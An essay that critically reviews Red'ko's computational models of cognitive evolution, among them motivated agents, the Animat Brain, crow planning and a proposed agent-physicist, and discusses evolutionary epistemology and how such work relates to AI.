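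In his 2014 paper, Red'ko assumes that genotype and phenotype have the same form. The same is true of the simulated lizards, whose genotype G and phenotype W are both lists of connection weights. An animal's genes do not list the connections in its brain one by one, which limits how far the assimilation results extend to real brains. Genes affect the brain through networks in which they regulate one another, and Red'ko has long taken Kauffman's networks seriously as a model of these. In a note on Kauffman's work, Red'ko (1998) found it plausible that early life had selected regulatory structures of this kind.

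### Food, danger and offspring

Red'ko's other main line of modelling gives agents several needs at once, which is the first step of his programme. It began with *The Model Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior* (Burtsev, Gusarev and Red'ko, 2000), in which agents had two motivations, food and sex.

A later model, in *Models of Cognitive Evolution*, placed agents in a world of two cells, one safe and one dangerous, which swapped roles every 100 steps. Agents that only learned settled into stable behaviour after about 5,000 steps, while evolution alone took 100,000. At any quiet moment about 40% of the evolved agents were dividing, compared with 3% of the learners. This is probably because the learning rule rewarded gains in resource, whereas evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants. When Red'ko combined the two, the agents behaved much like those that only learned,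 so the advantage he found with the lizards is not general.

In *The behavior of model organisms that have natural needs and motivations*, Koval' and Red'ko (2012) gave each agent its own cell, with a predator that was alternately active and inactive for ten steps at a time. The agent could rest, search for food, eat, prepare to reproduce, reproduce or defend itself. Its needs, in order of importance, were food, safety and reproduction. A need was unsatisfied while its level was below a threshold, and the most important unsatisfied need guided the agent's behavior. The agent learned which action to take from changes in the level of that need.

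The agents learned chains of actions, such as search, eat, search, eat. Koval' and Red'ko detected these by looking at 2,000 consecutive actions of an agent. If the actions had been random, any given sequence of four would have appeared about 1.5 times, but eight sequences appeared more than ten times each. Longer cycles of about 40 steps also formed, in which an agent built up its resource, then attended to its safety, then reproduced.

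Koval' and Red'ko built much of this into the model. Eating worked only immediately after searching, and reproduction only immediately after preparing for it, so the agents had to discover these pairs of actions but could not have invented others. Koval' and Red'ko also chose the thresholds and costs to make the behaviour natural, and excluded runs in which the population died before it had learned. There is better evidence for the order of the needs, which they let mutate in a separate run of 500,000 steps, or about 360 generations. Of the 98 agents alive at the end, 91 ranked food first, safety second and reproduction third, while the other seven put reproduction ahead of safety.

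The model in Red'ko and Sokhova's slides adds a need to explore and places the agents together in a world of 900 cells, with food and randomly moving predators. An agent senses its own cell and the four next to it. Its motivations to eat and to reproduce depend on its resource and on two parameters, R₀ and R₁. Its motivations to explore, M_I, and to stay safe, M_S, are constant for life. These four numbers form the genotype, which parents pass on with small mutations. At each step the agent acts on its strongest motivation.

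With 800 portions of food, almost one for every cell, safety became important in the evolved motivations, which makes sense because predators were then a greater danger than hunger. With 300 portions, reproduction became important instead, which is harder to explain. At 400 portions, a population that chose its leading motivation at random died out. This shows that it matters which need an agent acts on, but random choice is a weak baseline, because an agent that tries to reproduce when it is starving will do worse than one following almost any sensible rule, including the fixed ranking from 2012. Red'ko and Sokhova did not compare the two in the slides.

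In this model, only the balance between the needs evolved. The programmers supplied the needs, the action for each one and the rule for switching between them. That rule is the controller in Red'ko and Sokhova's example of a metasystem transition, so the model shows a controller at work but doesn't explain how one could arise.

An agent in a related model came closer to forming something new. It searched for food on a grid of 100 cells, 50 of which contained food. It began with no rules and generated all 80 possible combinations of situation and action, but after learning it used mainly 16. With these rules it ate any food in its own cell, moved or turned towards food nearby, and otherwise went forward. In a later version the agent also formed what Red'ko describes as internal concepts, such as "there is food in my cell". But it formed them using an averaging procedure that the programmers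 had added for that purpose, and it had only four cells to generalise about.

Red'ko has also compared a model of motivation with a real animal. With Nepomnyashchikh and Popov, he simulated caddisfly larvae, which live on the beds of ponds and streams and build tubular cases from sand and other particles. Large, flat particles save work, but a larva has to judge their size by touch. In the model, its motivation to attach particles changes at each step by

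M(t) = k₁M(t − 1) + ξ(t) + I(t),

where k₁ is slightly less than 1, ξ is random variation, and I is proportional to the relative difference in area between the current particle and the last one tested. A larger particle raises the motivation, and a high motivation keeps the larva building even if it then meets a few small ones. When the motivation falls too low, the larva looks for a new place. Both the simulated and the real larvae attached mostly large particles, and both varied widely in when they started and how many they used. The agreement is only qualitative, but it gives this model a check that the lizards and the 900-cell world do not have.

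## Could such models explain why science works, or help to build AI?

### An agent that expects results

Red'ko believes that prediction connects the dog's reflex to physics, and he built his most ambitious agent design, the "Animat Brain", around it. He and four colleagues described the project at a conference in 2002. The design follows the theory of functional systems, which the Soviet neurophysiologist Pyotr Anokhin developed between the 1930s and the 1970s. (His grandson Konstantin Anokhin, one of the four colleagues, suggested the project's name.) A functional system is a scheme of control aimed at a result useful to the organism, such as finding food. The animal predicts what an action will achieve, acts, compares the result with its prediction, and corrects itself if the two differ.

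In Red'ko's 2006 version, each functional system contains two neural networks. The Controller receives the current situation, including the state of the agent's own body, and chooses an action. The Model receives the situation and the action, and predicts the next situation. Only one functional system is active at a time, and it passes control to another through the links between them. The 2007 version arranges the functional systems in levels, with food, reproduction, safety and the gathering of knowledge at the top and smaller tactical goals below.

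How the agent learns depends on how wrong its prediction was. After a small error, it adjusts the connections in the active system and in those that were active a few steps earlier, which lets it learn a chain of actions. After a large error, it begins a "coarse search", in which it changes the links between systems, generates new systems at random and keeps those that best serve the current goal. For example, an agent whose usual path to food has become slightly longer needs only the small adjustments, but one that finds a wall across the path may need the search.

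This was mostly a plan. Red'ko used the simulated stockbrokers to test a possible building block, and the results made him cautious. The stockbrokers' task was so simple that evolution found the right choice directly and, in his words, to some extent "crushed" the more elaborate learning mechanism. He and his colleagues also began a different version, based on groups of neurons that fire together, and found that the need to make all the parts work together severely limited how they could design it.

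### Do crows make plans?

An Animat Brain predicts one step ahead. A plan joins several predictions, so it is closer to a multi-step deduction. Red'ko looked for planning in New Caledonian crows, which use tools in the wild. He began this work with Nepomnyashchikh in *Model of Plan Formation by New Caledonian Crows* (2015) and continued it with Burtsev in *Modeling of Mechanism of Plan Formation by New Caledonian Crows* (2016).

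In 2010 Alex Taylor and colleagues had given these crows a task with three steps. A crow had to pull up a string to get a short stick, use the short stick to get a long one out of a box, and use the long stick to reach food. As an illustration (this is not Red'ko's program), suppose an agent has already learned three separate predictions:

- pulling the string brings the short stick;
- using the short stick on the box brings the long stick;
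- using the long stick in the hole brings food.

The agent can work backwards from the food. It needs the long stick to get the food, the short stick to get the long one, and the string to get the short one. The agent can therefore perform the whole sequence correctly on its first attempt.

An agent without a plan can come to behave in the same way. Suppose it learns only how much each action is worth, and counts each later step for nine-tenths as much as the one before, as Red'ko's lizards do. Using the long stick brings food and is worth 1. Fetching the long stick is then worth 0.9, because it leads to something worth 1, and pulling the string is worth 0.81. The agent pulls the string because pulling has become valuable, and it need not represent the food. Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues, in *Cognitive processes associated with sequential tool use in New Caledonian crows*, warn that various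 mechanisms can produce such sequences. Taylor and colleagues found in 2012 that the crows don't need planning even to pull up a string with food on it, and that they react from moment to moment to the effects of their actions.

In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) designed a harder test, in which wooden screens hid each stage of the task from the others. In one version, the crow found a short stick and had to remember which of two hidden places held a stone and which held a second stick that was no use in this version. It had to extract the stone with the short stick, then drop the stone on a platform to release meat. In the reverse version, the crow started with a stone and needed to fetch a stick.

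The second experiment mixed both versions with "shortcut" trials, in which the crow had to take its stone directly to the meat and ignore the other tools. The third put the same kind of tool in both places, but the crow could get it out of only one of them. To pass, a crow had to choose correctly in 16 of 20 trials.

| Experiment | Crows tested | Crows that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, starting with a stick | 14 | 11, four of them with at most five errors |
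| 1, starting with a stone | 14 | 4 |
| 2, mixed with shortcuts | 8 | 4, after 25 to 69 trials |
| 3, starting with a stick | 3 | 3, within 20 trials |
| 3, starting with a stone | 3 | 1, within 60 trials |

Gruber and colleagues call this the first conclusive evidence that birds can plan several steps ahead while using tools. The crows that passed quickly are the best evidence, because a crow that has had 40 rewarded trials may have learned which place brings a reward. One crow, Saturn, made no errors in its first 20 trials with the stick, though it then failed the second experiment. The results of the third experiment are also hard to explain by habit, since the crows had never before had to choose by place rather than by tool. But only three crows took part in it, and all the crows had needed long training with hidden tools.

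The difference between sticks and stones matters for Red'ko's comparison with logic. Modus ponens works equally well whatever A and B are, but the crows did much worse when they started with a stone. Gruber and colleagues suggest that stones may be harder to hold or represent. If so, the crows can join predictions together, but how well they do it depends on what the predictions are about.

Other results conflict. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, found planning in the same species. However, Stockholm University's *Great apes and ravens plan without thinking* describes simulations of earlier planning experiments with apes and ravens, in which a learning model that could not imagine the future did as well as the animals had. A simulated crow that plans therefore shows only that planning is enough for the task. To show that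 real crows plan, a modeller would need a task on which the planning agent and the habit-learning agent behave differently, and Gruber's shortcut trials are a good place to start.

### Newton as an agent

In 2012 Red'ko imagined a distant goal for his research, an "agent-physicist" that would discover Newton's three laws without human help. He thought it natural to credit such an agent with human-level intelligence. Other researchers had suggested in 2011 that an artificial agent with human-level intelligence would be able to win an election against human candidates. Red'ko preferred physics because he considers scientific discovery the most serious kind of cognition. He started from Modest Vaintsvaig's models of an agent that watches solid bodies move and collide and tries to learn the regularities.

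The agent would be curious, ask questions about the world and answer them by experiment. It would also try to make its knowledge compact. For example, an agent that has recorded a thousand collisions between balls could store them all, or it could store the rule that the total of mass times velocity is the same before and after. The rule takes up less memory and covers collisions the agent has never seen. Red'ko's agent would be self-conscious and want to achieve the most. He added a society of similar agents, modelled on Galileo, Descartes, Kepler, Leibniz and Hooke, who would tell one another their results. Such a society could also supply the mutual checking that his five steps lack.

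Red'ko described this agent but did not build it. Researchers have since written programs that do part of what he described. Some have rediscovered Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation from noisy data, with no prior knowledge of physics. Others use language models to run experiments on unfamiliar simulated systems. Because language models are trained on text that covers Newton's laws, researchers also test them in simulated worlds where the laws are altered.

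Even a complete agent-physicist would leave Red'ko's original question open. If programmers supply its logic and algebra, its success shows that such reasoning can find laws, but not how the reasoning arose. Mathematics applies to a simulated world because someone wrote that world as equations, so an agent's success there cannot explain why mathematics applies to a world that nobody programmed. A robot that experimented on real balls would avoid this problem, though it would still need to develop its own mathematics.

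For the mathematics, Red'ko looks to Turchin's paper on set theory and its predictive logical rules. Turchin starts from the idea that to know something is to have a model that generates predictions. "17 is prime", for example, predicts that anyone who divides 17 by each whole number from 2 to 16 will get a remainder. On this view, mathematical statements are about what happens when someone carries out a procedure, and a theorem is a prediction, as is the dog's expectation of meat.

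This makes Red'ko's path more continuous, but it does not explain why a procedure on paper should match the motion of a falling stone. It also leaves a large gap between the two kinds of prediction. The dog expects meat because it has been given meat before, whereas the claim that there is no largest prime covers numbers that nobody will ever test.

Tuncer (2011), in *Evolutionary Foundations of Mathematics*, separately tried to bridge this gap, starting from the way predators and prey compare sizes, speeds and distances. Such comparisons put things in order, and Tuncer claims to prove that the members of any well-ordered set (one in which every non-empty part has a first member) satisfy Peano's axioms for the whole numbers. This is false, because the axioms require every member to have a successor. Five antelopes ranked by size are well ordered, but the largest has no successor.

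The proof would fail even with an endless supply of antelopes. If one endless line of antelopes stood behind another, a property could pass from each antelope to the next forever without reaching the second line, which violates the axiom of induction. So comparison can give an animal the idea of order, but not the idea that numbers go on without end or that induction reaches all of them. Tuncer quotes Marc Hauser and Elizabeth Spelke, who say that children learn the meanings of "one", "two" and "three" slowly, over months, and then leap to the whole system of counting.

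### Useful beliefs and true ones

Even if the programme produced a series of models leading from reflexes to proofs, it might not explain why science works. Natural selection favours useful behaviour, and it favours true beliefs only when they make behaviour more useful. Being right about electrons, for example, did not help our ancestors have more children. Red'ko noted in 2004 that the models of quantum mechanics are so abstract that human intuition has trouble with them.

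His brokers are a small example of the problem. Besides the forecasts that were far too large, Red'ko found some with the wrong sign, which predicted a fall when the price was about to rise. The brokers still made nearly optimal decisions. A forecast that consistently has the wrong sign contains the same information as a correct one, and the rest of the control system can adapt to it. Red'ko suggests that the forecasts were useful because they had the right shape, or did after a simple transformation such as a change of sign. Selection had thus preserved a real pattern in the prices. But a physicist's equation has to be correct as written, because other people will use it for purposes its author never considered.

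Evolutionary epistemologists reply that people get beyond their evolved intuition by stating theories in language and mathematics and testing them with instruments. Gerhard Vollmer accepts that this intuition evolved to fit only the world of medium sizes, speeds and times, which he calls the "mesocosm". Popper's idea that theories undergo their own selection serves the same purpose. Danakari, in *Evolutionary Epistemology of Evolutionary-Biological Preconditions Knowledge*, also warns against exaggerating the role of biological evolution in human cognition. The reply is reasonable, but it means that much of the success of physics is due to culture, which Red'ko's programme reaches only in its last step, if at all.

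Quantum mechanics also separates two things that Red'ko tends to treat together. Everyday causality fails there, as Lorenz noted. The theory gives the probability that a radioactive atom will decay in the next hour, but no cause for its decaying at one moment rather than another. Yet physicists derive the energy levels of hydrogen from Schrödinger's equation by ordinary mathematics, and measurements agree with the result. (Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proposed a special logic for quantum mechanics in 1936, but physicists still calculate with the usual one.)

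Deduction therefore works in a domain where the animal's categories fail and where selection never tested anyone's reasoning, so its usefulness to animals cannot explain why it works there. The logician's answer, that valid steps preserve truth, is a better explanation. Evolution may explain how people became able to take such steps, but it does not make the steps valid.

### Can science vouch for itself?

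Red'ko wanted to justify human thinking as well as explain it. In 2004 he wrote that models of cognitive evolution could, surprisingly, give epistemology, which he playfully calls an "unnatural" science, a firm basis in natural science. But natural science is itself a product of human reasoning. Biologists infer evolution from fossils and genes, and a simulation depends on mathematics and on circuits that carry out logical operations. Anyone who seriously doubts human thinking has to doubt these too. No simulation could count against modus ponens, because the person interpreting the output would have to use it.

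The philosopher Alvin Plantinga uses the problem to argue that if unguided evolution selects for behaviour and not for truth, people who believe it produced their minds have a reason to distrust all their beliefs, including that one. The essay does not discuss the circularity.

W. V. Quine gave the best-known reply in 1969, arguing that worries about circularity have little point once philosophers stop trying to derive science from something more certain. People can then use what they know to study how they know it, much as they use their eyes to study the eye. This can still reveal faults, such as the blind spot in each eye. A model of cognitive evolution might similarly show that a habit such as looking for a cause behind every regular sequence served animals well but sometimes misleads scientists.

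Quine's reply helps Red'ko only if he gives up the "drama" of having to choose between doubting all of science and justifying the thinking behind it. The circle is harmless because the enquiry starts by trusting most of what people already know. Red'ko's models could then help explain where human reasoning came from and where it is likely to go wrong, without having to prove that it can be trusted.

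### A solid-state physics for AI

Red'ko's hopes for AI do not depend on settling any of this. In both 2004 and 2006 he compared the study of cognitive evolution with solid-state physics, the scientific basis of microelectronics in the second half of the twentieth century. Physicists found solids interesting regardless of the applications, so the science developed quickly and the technology benefited. Red'ko regards AI as an applied field that uses the principles of natural intelligence, and thinks it needs a similar scientific foundation. He expects the origin of intelligence to interest scientists for its own sake, and cognitive evolution research and AI to enrich each other. *Adaptive behaviour models* (Red'ko 2008) again presented research on artificial animals as a biologically inspired approach to AI.

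AI has since advanced far without this foundation. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem in theoretical computer science, as Scott Aaronson described that month in *The Mathocalypse*. Building a machine that can prove hard theorems therefore does not require a theory of how thinking evolved, although such a theory could still be useful.

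A theory of cognitive evolution could help improve AI even if it comes after working systems, for instance by explaining why a system reasons well on one kind of problem and badly on another. Steam engines may be a better comparison here than microchips. They had pumped water out of mines for about a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the limits of their efficiency in 1824, and engineers later used his theory to improve them.

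Research on animal learning has already contributed to AI in this way. In 1982 Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton simulated classical conditioning with a single neuron-like element, and they later developed much of modern reinforcement learning, which AI companies now use to train language models. Red'ko traces the method's ideas back to the simple adaptive automata that Mikhail Tsetlin studied in the Soviet Union in the 1960s. Red'ko's model lizards and brokers use reinforcement learning too, so his work has so far mainly applied ideas from AI to model animals.
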